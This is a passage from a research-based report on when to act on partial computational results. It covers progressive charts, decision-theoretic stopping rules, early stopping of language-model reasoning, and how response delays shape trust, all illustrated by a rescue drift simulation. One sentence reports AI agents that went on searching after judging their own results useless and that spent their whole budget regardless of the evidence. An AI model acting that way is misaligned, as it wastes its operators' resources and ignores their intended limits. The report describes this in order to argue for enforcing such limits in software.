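where r is a constant that the designer sets in advance. It determines where the sequence is tightest compared with an ordinary interval, and 12.5 puts that point near 100 tracks. The logarithm grows slowly as tracks accumulate, and this growth pays for the unlimited looks.

The table shows what each method costs in width if the share stays at 58%.

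| Tracks | Ordinary 95% interval | Widened for ten looks | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48–68% | 45–71% | 43–73% |
| 400 | 53–63% | 52–64% | 50–66% |
| 1,000 | 55–61% | 54–62% | 53–63% |
| 1,600 | 56–60% | Not valid: the ten looks are over | 54–62% |

The confidence sequence is 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary interval. In the rescue, the extra width means a longer wait. With updates once a minute, the ordinary interval first lies entirely above 50% at minute 2, the widened interval at minute 3 and the confidence sequence at minute 4. The widened interval is better for a simulation with ten scheduled updates. A confidence sequence is better when nobody knows how long the computation will run or how often people will check it. Neither method corrects for a bad order or a wrong wind forecast.

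### Drawing an unfinished result

Error bars, the obvious way to draw these intervals, work badly at the start of a run. Fisher, Drucker and König found that early intervals could be far wider than the values themselves. In one of their charts, the interval for a single airline's average delay ran from about −700 to +700, which squashed the other bars until they were almost invisible and made the least certain estimate the easiest to see. People using the chart sometimes switched the error bars off, and then couldn't tell which estimates had settled.

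Researchers have proposed shaded bars that start pale and spread out, then become narrow and dark as the estimate settles. In *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Progressive Visualization*, Procopio, Mosca and colleagues compared shaded bars with ordinary error bars on moving charts and found no difference in speed or errors, though only 26 people took part.

Fisher, Drucker and König also suggested showing the chance that one value will end up larger than another. With 58 of 100 tracks in the north, the chance that the north will still lead after 1,000 tracks is about 95%, assuming every split was equally plausible beforehand. The coordinator can use this to judge whether more tracks are likely to change the advice, which the interval shows only indirectly. But a coordinator who sees "95%" beside the word "north" could easily mistake it for the chance that the person is in the north, which is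 58% in the simulation. Words such as "lead unlikely to change" would be safer.

A third design shows the estimate's recent history. Patil, Richer and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Early Decision Making with Progressive Bar Charts*, drew the last few values beside each current bar, with older ones fainter. The reader can see how much the estimate has been moving without knowing what a 95% interval is. History can also reveal a fault that the interval doesn't show. Random sampling moves an estimate both up and down, while tracks in a bad order tend to push it steadily in one direction. A coordinator who sees "71% north, down from 74% and 78%" has a reason to distrust the interval of 67–74%.

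ParcoursVis updates its picture of 10 million patients every two seconds and finishes in under 20 seconds. It leaves out uncertainty marks because Assor and colleagues judged that users could not make sense of them on so many items in so short a time. Instead, users can see which parts of the picture are unsettled because those parts keep moving, though a part that stays still for a while may still change. For computations that take longer than about 30 seconds, Assor and colleagues suggest showing uncertainty explicitly, so a ten-minute drift simulation should include it.

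ParcoursVis also suppresses some movement. It normally sorts treatments by how common they are, so two with nearly equal shares could keep swapping places. To prevent this, the tool applies hysteresis, leaving the order alone unless the shares differ by more than about two percentage points. The same remedy could stop the coordinator's advice from flipping. With the standard settings, the layout was completely stable once the program had processed 40% of the data. But damping a display also removes some of the movement that would have warned users. Two points is a small difference to hide in a chart of treatments, but it could be the whole lead in a close choice between north and south.

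IncVisage, a tool that Rahman, Aliakbarpour and colleagues describe in *I've Seen "Enough"* (2017), avoids the flicker by withholding detail until the data support it. An ordinary sampled trend line shows every point at once, and all of them jump around as the sample grows. IncVisage starts with a flat line at the overall average, then splits it in two at the most informative place, perhaps showing that values rise towards the end. It then splits one of those pieces, and so on. It treats heatmaps similarly, dividing one block into four at a time. Each new picture adds a single feature, starting with the most prominent.

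The drawback is that early pictures are deliberately crude, and any mistake in an early split carries into later ones. Rahman and colleagues tried building each picture from scratch and found that this was not much more accurate and took far more computation. A search map could similarly show one undivided area at first, separate north from south when the tracks justify it, and later mark smaller zones within the leading area.

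### What people do with partial charts

The first evidence came from sampleAction, for which Fisher, Drucker and König recruited three data experts from different parts of a large company: one who managed servers, one in games marketing and one who studied social media. Each supplied about a million rows of their own data. All three asked at least a dozen questions, including some they would probably never have tried if each had meant a long wait. The server manager spotted an unexpected column almost at once, found error codes mixed in with his data, and corrected the query. Early results clearly help people catch a badly framed question, but a study of three people with no comparison system can't show much more than that.

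*How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2017) reports a controlled experiment in which 24 students explored data for up to 12 minutes with each of three displays and said aloud anything they noticed. One display was almost instantaneous. A "blocking" display showed nothing for 6 or 12 seconds and then the complete chart, and a progressive display filled the same delay with ten improving estimates. Students made 1.48 observations a minute with the instantaneous display, 1.36 with the progressive one and 1.07 with the blocking one. The progressive display's lead over the blocking one was statistically significant, but its shortfall against the instantaneous one was not.

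However, nobody checked whether the observations were true, so a display that encouraged quick mistakes would have scored just as well. Students also waited for the complete chart less often with the progressive display (after 46% of their actions, compared with 56%). Some waited until the error bars had narrowed. One said that the blocking display "made me feel more confident about what I saw".

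Patil and colleagues measured how accurately people compared values on bar charts that updated every second, with or without confidence intervals and with or without recent history. Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing 18% of the data, whichever design they used. History alone worked about as well as intervals alone, and participants' comments favoured the designs with history.

Designers cannot apply the 18% as a rule to other tasks, because accuracy depends on how close the leading options are. In the rescue, 18% of the run is 180 tracks. If an endless run would put 58% of tracks in the north, 180 tracks will favour the north about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 70% if an endless run would put only 52% there.

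The IncVisage user studies suggest that design can matter. Rahman and colleagues report that participants judged well when to stop and made effective decisions, especially compared with ordinary online sampling. This need not contradict Patil and colleagues, who added information to bars that kept moving, whereas IncVisage changes what appears in the first place.

Procopio and colleagues tested four ways in which partial results might mislead people. Participants in their online experiments watched bar charts that took two minutes to settle and answered questions such as which of five parts had sold least. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and nothing for speed. Even so, they answered after 14 seconds on average, and nobody waited until the end. They were wrong on about 10% of the questions that required comparing all the bars, close to the 8% in Patil and colleagues' study.

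In the first experiment, with 352 people, the researchers varied how much the bars and their error ranges fluctuated. Neither affected accuracy, but larger swings in the bars slowed people down when they had to compare all five. The researchers suspect that participants averaged the moving bars by eye and largely ignored the error ranges. If so, that would help explain why adding intervals made no difference in Patil and colleagues' study. It is also a reason not to rely on an interval alone to make a coordinator wait.

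False patterns did more damage. In the second experiment, 216 people saw bars that, in most groups, showed a misleading pattern for five seconds. This reduced accuracy on every type of question and also lowered confidence on the harder ones. Procopio and colleagues say in one place that the harm was greatest when the pattern appeared early, and in another that it was greatest around the time people decided. Most people answered within 10 to 20 seconds, so a pattern between 5 and 10 seconds fits both descriptions. People can therefore cope with random fluctuation but not with a consistent false pattern. Data in a bad order produce such patterns, so shuffling the tracks probably protects the coordinator more than any choice of error bar.

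The other two experiments found little harm. In one, 33 people could direct the computation towards particular bars, and many did so in ways that didn't suit the question. They took longer but were no less accurate. In the other, 133 people first learned which item had come top or bottom the year before. In 6% of trials they then focused the computation on that item, again without making more mistakes.

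All these experiments used charts, and none of them tested how people respond to an AI recommendation. Someone reading a chart works out the answer from the data, and the participants had been told that the bars were provisional. A coordinator who reads "go north" is given a conclusion and may hold on to it after the tracks have turned south. An outdated sales ranking is a weak test of that. The stakes were also low, since a wrong answer in Procopio and colleagues' experiments cost only a 25-cent bonus. The results are a good reason to try progressive displays in decision support, but they don't show how often people would follow early advice that later proves wrong.

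The healthcare professionals who used ParcoursVis didn't notice that its results were provisional, which Assor and colleagues count as a success. That is a success for a doctor browsing treatment histories, who will still be looking when the results become final a few seconds later. But a coordinator who launches at minute 4 needs to know that the figure on the screen is provisional.

### Checking an early answer afterwards

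Some interfaces let people act on an early answer and check it later. Moritz, Fisher and colleagues (2017) call this optimistic visualization in *Trust, but Verify*. Their system, Pangloss, shows an approximate chart straight away. An analyst who sees something important presses a "remember" button and keeps working while the system computes the exact result in the background. The analyst can then compare the two and correct any conclusion that the exact result doesn't support. The researchers tried the idea with five expert users. Procopio and colleagues note that the work also exposed the risk that false patterns in early charts could mislead people into stopping too soon.

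ProReveal, one of the systems that Jung and Jo rebuilt, lets users attach a finding to a chart, such as "there are more action films than comedies". The system retests the finding with every update and reports how well the data so far support it. Jung and Jo's version reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. Like an ordinary interval, an ordinary p-value becomes less reliable when people look repeatedly, so a finding can appear to pass several checks and still fail when all the data are in.

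The coordinator's decision takes the place of the "remember" button. When they choose the north at minute 6, the system should save the figure on the screen, along with the number of tracks and the wind forecast it was based on. It can then compare later results with that record without the coordinator having to do anything.

Optimism works for analysts because they can usually redo a chart. The coordinator can redirect the helicopter only until minute 12, so a correction at minute 13 is of no use to the search. The check has to finish while the decision is still reversible, and the notice has to include the deadline. It should appear only when the result would change the decision, since nobody needs an alert that 58% has become 57%. For example:

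> The forecast now favours SOUTH (61% of 900 tracks). It favoured NORTH (58%) when you chose at minute 6, but a new wind report changed it. You can redirect until minute 12.

The reason for a late reversal matters as much as the reversal itself, because chance alone will almost never produce one. If 348 of 600 properly shuffled tracks end in the north at minute 6, the south can take the lead only if fewer than 152 of the remaining 400 end in the north. That is less than 38%, when about 58% is expected. A late reversal therefore means that something other than sampling, such as the wind data or the order of the tracks, has changed or gone wrong. If the system can't identify the cause, the notice should state that, because the coordinator may then have grounds to doubt both figures.

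When the full run agrees with the early answer, a quiet update is enough. It should read "all 1,000 tracks finished: still north" rather than "north confirmed", because the later tracks use the same wind forecast as the earlier ones and so don't test whether that forecast is right. A coordinator who reads "confirmed" may believe that someone has checked the answer and not bother to radio the ship.

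## Deciding whether to act on a partial result or wait

A running interval shows only how much a forecast may still change. Whether the coordinator should wait depends on how much a better forecast could improve the choice of search area, and on what happens to the person in the water in the meantime.

### How Protos decided when to stop

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013, first presented in 1991) describes Protos, an experimental program that made this comparison for medical emergencies. Protos recommended one of two treatments while it was still calculating the probability of a disease.

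Protos gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The utility depended on the treatment, the patient's true condition and the time that had passed, so treating a severe illness was worth less after two minutes than at once. With only two possible conditions, the expected utility of each treatment is a straight line when plotted against the probability of disease. The two lines cross at a threshold, which equals

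harm of treating a healthy patient / (harm of treating a healthy patient + benefit of treating a sick one)

Treating is better than not treating only when the probability is above the threshold. Delay reduces the benefit of treating and so raises the threshold, which means a probability that justifies treatment now may no longer justify it a minute later.

Protos calculated an upper and a lower bound on the probability, and these moved closer together as the calculation continued. Once both bounds were on the same side of the threshold, more computing could not change the recommendation. Until then, Protos treated every value between the bounds as equally likely and used the midpoint as its best estimate. Before each new step, it estimated how much the step would improve the decision on average and subtracted the loss from the delay. It stopped when the result was zero or less.

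In one case, Protos assessed whether a patient needed a dangerous ventilation treatment for a life-threatening respiratory condition or had a minor reaction that would probably clear up. When delay was treated as very harmful, it stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the treatment. When delay was treated as less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds, until the upper bound fell below the threshold, and gave the same recommendation. In a cardiac case, it took 115 seconds to recommend treating heart failure. When the researchers changed the case to give the patient lower blood pressure, which made delay more harmful, it made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, while the bounds still allowed either decision.

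The cases were simplified, and Rutledge himself supplied the emergency medicine expertise. Other algorithms could have solved them exactly in less time, but the researchers wanted one whose answers improved gradually. Protos therefore shows how the rule works but doesn't provide evidence that it helps doctors.

### The calculation for the rescue

Suppose the helicopter is already in the air when the alert comes, so the coordinator could choose an area after one minute of computing. The simulation has finished 100 tracks, and the estimate for the north is 0.58 with a standard error of 0.05. The person's chance of survival is 0.40 higher if the helicopter searches the right area first. (These numbers are illustrative, like all those for the rescue.)

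A correct choice is worth 0.40 in either area, so the threshold is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.40), or 0.5, and the coordinator should search the north first. If colder water made a correct choice worth 0.60 in the south, the threshold would rise to 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60), or 0.6. The coordinator should then search the south first, even though most tracks end in the north.

With the threshold at 0.5, more tracks are useful only if they reverse the lead. There is about a 5.5% chance that an endless run would favour the south. If it did, the south would lead by about 4.2 percentage points on average, so switching would raise the chance of survival by about 0.40 × 0.042, or 0.017. Removing all the sampling uncertainty would therefore raise the expected chance of survival by 0.055 × 0.017, or about 0.0009. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) calls this kind of figure the expected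 value of perfect information and uses it as an upper limit on what further evidence can add.

In practice, waiting gains less than the ceiling. The table compares the expected gain in survival with two possible losses from delay, assuming 100 new tracks a minute.

| Further wait | Expected gain | Cost at 0.01 a minute | Cost at 0.0001 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.00012 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
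| 2 minutes | 0.00031 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 3 minutes | 0.00044 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 9 minutes (the full run) | 0.00072 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |

If each minute lowers the chance of survival by 0.01, a two-minute wait lowers it by 0.02, over twenty times the ceiling. The coordinator should send the helicopter north now, even though the 95% interval of 48–68% includes 50%. When the interval includes the threshold, the better choice is in doubt, but resolving the doubt may not be worth the time. If each minute lowers the chance by only 0.0001, perhaps because the person is in a life raft, the coordinator should wait. Three minutes is the best length to plan for, because the delay from a full run would lower the chance of survival by more than its result would raise it.

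The calculation assumes that the uncertainty in the estimate follows a bell curve, that every minute of delay does the same harm, and that the helicopter does nothing useful while it waits. It also leaves out model uncertainty by treating the share of tracks in the north as the probability that the person is there.

Dropping that last assumption changes what the coordinator should do. Suppose the tracks cover the same five equally plausible wind forecasts as before. Only the forecast that puts 36% of tracks in the north would change the decision. If the coordinator learned that it was correct, switching to the south would add 0.40 × (0.64 − 0.36), or 0.112. The chance of this is one in five, so finding out which forecast is right is worth about 0.022, roughly 24 times as much as removing all the sampling uncertainty. That could barely justify waiting two minutes for a ship's wind report,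 which would lose 0.02 at 0.01 a minute, and only if the report showed which forecast was right. It is better to send the helicopter north and call the ship during the flight.

### Putting the calculation on the screen

The coordinator shouldn't have to do this arithmetic. For the case above, the screen could read:

> The recommendation is to go north now. More tracks are unlikely to change this, and each minute of waiting lowers the chance of survival by about 1 in 100. The wind could change it, so it's worth asking a ship about the wind while the helicopter flies.

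The first line shows the coordinator what could still change if they wait. From "58%, range 48–68%" alone, they would have to work that out themselves. The line should also give the source of any remaining doubt.

An interface should show the cost of delay beside the partial result. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) defines this cost as the expected utility of the best action now minus that of the best action later. Horvitz and Seiver used it in an experimental system for deciding which injured people to take to hospital first. In one example, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely had a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed would make little difference. But a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull made immediate transport worthwhile. A display that showed only the most likely diagnosis would have hidden this reason to hurry.

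Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, apply similar reasoning to the display itself. Their Vista system, which went into service at NASA's Mission Control in 1993, helped engineers monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. It listed possible faults by probability and possible actions by expected utility. Horvitz and Barry proposed showing extra information only if it could improve the engineer's action enough to justify the time spent reading it. By this standard, the full table above would be a poor display for a coordinator whose answer is "go now". They report that experts and trainees liked Vista, but give no measurements of whether it improved their decisions.

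The button for sending the helicopter should work throughout the simulation run, even when the system recommends waiting, since the coordinator may have information that the simulation lacks. Pressing the button should not stop the simulation.

Acting early is safer when the first step is easy to reverse. In *Open challenges for Machine Learning based Early Decision-Making research*, Bondu, Achenchabe and colleagues (2022) separate the losses caused by delay, by being wrong and by changing course, which wastes any work the new plan can't reuse. If the helicopter flies north for two minutes and then turns back, it loses up to four minutes, or 0.04. But 200 more tracks would reverse the lead only about 2.5% of the time, so the expected loss is at most about 0.001, compared with a certain 0.02 for waiting. If the routes to both areas start with the same two minutes of flight, as in the earlier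 decision table, changing course loses nothing. The interface should therefore offer "start towards both areas, choose in two minutes" whenever the routes share a first step.

### Where the rule can fail

Someone has to supply the utilities, so Horvitz and Rutledge asked decision-makers to imagine an instant cure that carried a risk of immediate, painless death. The highest risk a person would accept instead of ordinary treatment after a given delay measures how bad that delay is. The researchers expressed these risks in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The coordinator's 0.01 a minute is 10,000 micromorts a minute. Few people can answer such questions precisely, and Horvitz and Rutledge found that small changes in the utilities sometimes changed the recommended action.

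For the rescue, survival curves drawn up with experts would be a more natural source. Horvitz and Seiver obtained such curves from trauma specialists and found that survival did not fall at a steady rate, so the harm from another minute's delay depended on how much time had already passed. A rescue system would similarly need to know how long the person had been in the water. Costs can also change after a system is released. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) notes that one leading method can adapt only if someone gives it the new costs in detail.

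A rough estimate of the loss from delay is often enough. The advice to go north without waiting holds for any loss above 0.0009 a minute, because waiting even one minute would then lose more than perfect sampling could gain. The designer can calculate this break-even rate and ask coordinators only whether the true rate is clearly higher or lower. If it is too close to call, the screen should show that the choice is close.

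A rule that looks only one step ahead can also stop the computation too early. Suppose each minute of waiting loses 0.00013 in value. The next minute of computing gains 0.00012, so the one-step rule stops. But two minutes gain 0.00031 and lose 0.00026, so waiting is worthwhile. A single batch of 100 tracks can rarely overturn the lead, but two batches together have a better chance. Horvitz and Rutledge saw the value of computing become positive again after it had reached zero. They also saw the opposite failure, in which every next step looked worthwhile while the expected outcome kept getting worse.

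*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives the exact condition for stopping, which counts the value of all the later steps that a computation makes possible. This condition is usually too hard to calculate, but software can easily compare waits of one, two, three and nine minutes, as in the table. The comparison is worth making. Bondu and colleagues report that, for classifying data as it arrives, a method that estimated costs at future times had the best results then available, and that much of its success came from looking ahead. Yet most methods still act on current confidence alone, according to *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024).

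A correct rule helps only if people follow it, and people sometimes stop too early and sometimes wait too long. *Human Speed-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Search* (Aperjis, Huberman and Wu, 2010) examined 1,536 questions on Yahoo Answers. Users with fewer answers tended to wait longer for another, which is sensible, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.15). The paper also cites laboratory studies in which people stopped too early when they couldn't return to an option they had passed over, and searched for too long when they could. The coordinator can always return to the north, which may encourage too much waiting.

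Displaying the consequences of delay could cause the opposite problem. In a pathology experiment with 28 participants, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that the average weight people gave to AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. "Go NORTH now" might also discourage the coordinator from calling the ship. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that advice can make decisions worse by leading people to stop gathering valuable information. The message should therefore include the radio call in the recommended action. Nobody has tested such a message with coordinators, so it is not clear whether it would be enough.

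### When a language model should start and stop reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which raises the same question of when to stop. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (Zheng and Chen, October 2026) describes a system that also decides whether to start. It takes an immediate answer from a small model, then estimates the chance that reasoning would correct the answer minus the chance that it would make it wrong. If the difference is large enough, the model starts to reason. The system checks the provisional answer from time to time and stops the reasoning once the model strongly favours one option.

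On 768 multiple-choice questions, this approach took 46.30% less time than reasoning on every question up to a fixed limit, averaging 5.1 seconds instead of 9.4. Accuracy fell from 85.55% to 84.38%. In a separate comparison with the same starting rule, early stopping alone saved 34.09% of the time, and the number of correct answers fell from 654 to 652.

Waiting can be the better choice even when it would correct very few answers. The system interrupted the model on 369 questions, saving about 5.3 seconds on each, and letting it finish would have corrected 2 answers. If a correct answer added 0.40 to the probability of survival, as in the rescue, finishing would add about 0.0022 per question. If each minute of delay subtracted 0.01, the extra time would subtract only 0.0009, so the coordinator should let the model finish. An estimate based on two answers is very rough, and these were test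 questions, not emergencies. But Zheng and Chen also warn that applications in which some errors are more serious than others need their own criteria for accepting an early answer.

Reasoning also lacks the guaranteed bounds that Protos relied on. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a word problem about two people's ages, with a correct answer of 109. When asked for a provisional answer at seven points during its reasoning, the model gave 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that stopped as soon as two answers agreed would have returned 99.

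Longer reasoning isn't always safer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks, and no method was best in every case. Most methods failed mainly by stopping too soon. But after a model had reached a correct answer, its later attempts were wrong up to 21% of the time, depending on the model and task.

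Designers can instead measure how often stopping early produces an error that full reasoning would have avoided. Dong and colleagues use questions with known answers to choose a stopping rule that keeps such errors below a set share of all questions, such as 5%, with 95% confidence. The rule can be trained to examine provisional answers, or it can stop after a fixed length of reasoning. On mathematics problems with Qwen3 models, the trained rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more computation than the fixed length, but on a broad multiple-choice test the fixed length saved more. The error limit applied only to the kind of question used to set the rule. When the researchers moved rules to a different task, errors exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 cases, and resetting the rules on the new task fixed this. A rescue service would therefore need to test a stopping rule on its own questions.

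The software should then enforce the rule, because telling a model about it may not work. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), AI agents, mostly small ones, kept searching after judging their own search results useless. Giving one agent permission to stop made it stop earlier, but without regard to the evidence. Agents with a stated budget tended to keep searching until it ran out.

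## How response time and streaming change trust

Even with a good stopping rule, the coordinator has to wait for some answers, and people treat the length of a wait as evidence about the answer. They may attribute a slow answer to careful work, a hard problem, a poor algorithm or a broken connection. How an interface delivers an answer can therefore change how much people trust it, even if the wording stays the same.

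### What people infer from a wait

Early research on response time was mostly about keeping users' attention. Robert Miller proposed response-time thresholds in 1968, and later guidance settled on three. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises them: a response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second preserves the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. These limits are still sensible for acknowledging a click, but they don't predict whether the user will believe the answer.

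Tan and colleagues had people use a chatbot whose first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Afterwards, 140 of the 240 participants said they had noticed a delay. Of those 140, about 45% said it made little or no difference to them, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits. One person who had waited 20 seconds wrote that the delay "made me question if my internet cut off".

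Any of these inferences can be wrong. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that on days when a chatbot provider's servers were congested, answers took longer but contained less reasoning. A user who took the delay as a sign of extra reasoning would have been wrong. A drift simulation normally produces more tracks when given more time, but not if the computer is busy with something else. The interface should show the coordinator how many tracks are finished, so that they don't have to guess from the elapsed time.

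### Experiments on slow answers

The main evidence that slowness harms trust in algorithms comes from Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. In seven studies with 1,928 people, they told participants how long a colleague or an algorithm had taken to predict something, such as a product's sales. In one study, participants rated the accuracy of a colleague's slow predictions 4.85 out of 7 on average, and quick ones 3.34. They rated the algorithm's slow predictions 4.69 and its quick ones 4.91. Slowness therefore lowered the algorithm's rating much less than it raised the colleague's.

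Participants thought both the colleague and the algorithm had put more effort into slow predictions. But 81% considered prediction difficult for a person, while 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. People who saw more effort in a colleague's prediction rated it as more accurate, but perceived effort made no difference to ratings of the algorithm. In two further studies, the researchers described some predictions as very difficult because little information was available. Participants then rated slow predictions higher than quick ones, on average across people and algorithms.

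Speed also affected people's choices when money was at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches and chose three, earning a bonus for each correct one. The screen displayed the algorithm's response time as either 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. Participants picked fast predictions 63.5% of the time, although the researchers had assigned the times at random. An earlier football study suggests that the effect grows with use. People who saw only slow predictions rated the first one 0.44 points lower than people who saw only fast ones, and the twelfth 0.78 points lower.

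*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants made simple visual judgements with an algorithm's advice. When the algorithm responded slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones less, though the improvement for bad algorithms was weaker. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to compare the algorithm's way of estimating with their own. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance, because it varied the quality of the advice as well as its speed. However, the tasks were far simpler than the parole decisions that Park and colleagues suggest might justify a slower system.

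In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) ran a paid laboratory experiment with 116 students, varying the AI's response time and whether the task called for quick or slow thinking. In both kinds of task, students showed less algorithm aversion (reluctance to use an algorithm's advice) when the AI took longer to respond. Whether lower aversion is an improvement depends on how often the advice was right.

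In the chatbot experiment, each of the 240 participants used GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks. After the initial delay, the text appeared at the same pace for everyone. Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. But their trust ratings and the number of questions they asked did not differ reliably with the delay. The differences in thoughtfulness and usefulness were small, and the participants had no deadline or anything to lose by waiting.

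### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Chatbots normally stream their answers, so the user watches the text appear as the model writes it. An operator can save money by storing earlier answers in a cache and reusing them when someone asks the same question again. A cached answer can appear all at once.

A server fault accidentally randomized the speed of some answers on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered a question, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. The developers meant replays to look like normal streaming, but the fault shortened the pauses. The typical replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer to the same set of questions.

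Chen and colleagues used these random draws as an experiment. Among votes that chose a winner, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points. The researchers also compared votes on 265 texts that were shown both ways. These texts won 57% of their votes when visitors had watched them being written and 29% when they had appeared at once. Voters were also 12 points more likely to call the replayed version superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

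Part of the penalty came from the contrast with another answer that was still being written. But replays also received fewer thumbs-up when both answers were replays, so contrast can't explain all of it. Many of the questions were short and common, such as what the capital of France is, and the result may not apply to long or unusual ones. The votes measure which answer people preferred, not whether they would have acted on it.

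Chen and colleagues used daily congestion to separate the effect of waiting time from the effect of content in 324,029 conversations where both models generated new answers. Answers that took longer to finish gained no detectable advantage in the vote. The plausible effects of doubling the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. But each doubling lowered the chance that the visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from a base of 23%. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

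The researchers found a similar drop in questions across 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use, where it began at much shorter delays. People may stop asking because they have what they need, so asking fewer questions doesn't always harm them. But a coordinator might not ask the question that would have exposed an outdated wind forecast.

The pace of streaming matters too, though less. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI whose text appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or in backwards or random order. People found 600 words a minute, slightly faster than average reading speed, the most comfortable and rated that text highest for quality, though the effect on quality was small. One participant liked the slow version because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power".

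At 600 words a minute, a 200-word explanation takes 20 seconds to appear, which suits someone reading along. An urgent recommendation should appear all at once. Otherwise, a coordinator might act on "go north" before the words "unless the ship reports a change in the wind" appear.

### Why the results differ

The experiments varied different things and measured different responses.

| Experiment | What varied | What researchers measured | Result |
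|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | The stated time an algorithm took to make a prediction | Accuracy ratings; choices for a bonus | Slow predictions did worse |
| Park and colleagues | An algorithm's speed on visual tasks | Use of good and bad advice | Slowness helped people tell them apart |
| Lebedeva and colleagues | An AI's response time | Aversion to its advice | Slowness reduced aversion |
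| Tan and colleagues | The delay before the first word | Ratings; number of questions | Slow answers seemed more thoughtful; trust did not change |
| Chen and colleagues, replays | Whether text streamed or appeared at once | Votes | Streamed text did better |
| Chen and colleagues, congestion | The time to the last word | Votes; further questions | No detectable change in votes; fewer questions |

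Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement. Efendić and colleagues give image recognition as an example of a task that was easy for people but, at the time, difficult for algorithms. If participants in the visual experiment saw image recognition that way, a slow response would have looked like the right amount of effort. People may also expect a chatbot to need a few seconds to write a slogan or weigh up a job offer.

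The effect of a delay also depends on which part of the wait changed. People can use a delay to think if they sit through it, but not if they only read that an algorithm took 12 seconds. A pause before the first word may look like thinking, but slow text does not if the user is already reading it. The finding that a 9-second start seems more thoughtful than a 2-second one is therefore compatible with the finding that a longer total time does not win more votes. A replay removes both the wait and the chance to read along.

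Some findings still conflict. Students in the laboratory were less averse to a slow AI, while people choosing football predictions avoided a slow algorithm, though both groups were playing for money. Task difficulty doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the students responded similarly in both kinds of task. In a supplementary study by Efendić and colleagues, people rated slow predictions from an algorithm of average expertise as more accurate, the reverse of the main finding. Expectations may also have changed since 2020, now that chatbots offer slower modes for harder questions, but none of these experiments tested that.

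It is unclear why streaming helps. People may give credit for visible effort, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually. Chen and colleagues suggest telling half of the readers that software sets the pace of the text regardless of what the model is doing. If streaming helps those readers less, people were probably giving credit for effort.

The football experiments are the closer comparison for the rescue, because a drift forecast is also a calculation that people probably expect to be easy for a computer. Coordinators may therefore trust a forecast that takes ten minutes less than one that takes ten seconds, even though the longer run has less sampling uncertainty. The interface can counter this by showing how the extra time improved the forecast.

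### Showing work and estimating time

The labour illusion is the tendency to value a service more when its work is visible, even if the results are the same. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton described it in 2011, reporting experiments that Chen and colleagues summarise. On a simulated travel site, people who watched a list of the airlines being searched while they waited valued the service more than people who got identical results immediately. The number of sites actually searched made no difference to how much people valued the service. When the same display ran for between 10 and 60 seconds, people tended to value the service less the longer they waited.

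Designers can honestly show a system's work if the display gives users information they need. "420 of 1,000 tracks finished" helps the coordinator judge how settled the forecast is. The age of the wind data should be just as prominent, because a map filling up with tracks could otherwise make a bad forecast look thorough. Long lists of a language model's reasoning steps raise similar problems.

Research on progress bars has mostly tried to make waits feel shorter. In *Rethinking the Progress Bar*, Harrison, Amento and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of bars that all took 5.5 seconds. Bars that sped up towards the end felt faster than steady ones, while a late pause made the wait feel longer. According to *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), some other studies found that bars which start fast and slow down work better,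 and others that people prefer steady ones. The traditional advice to show an indicator has more support than any particular pattern of movement.

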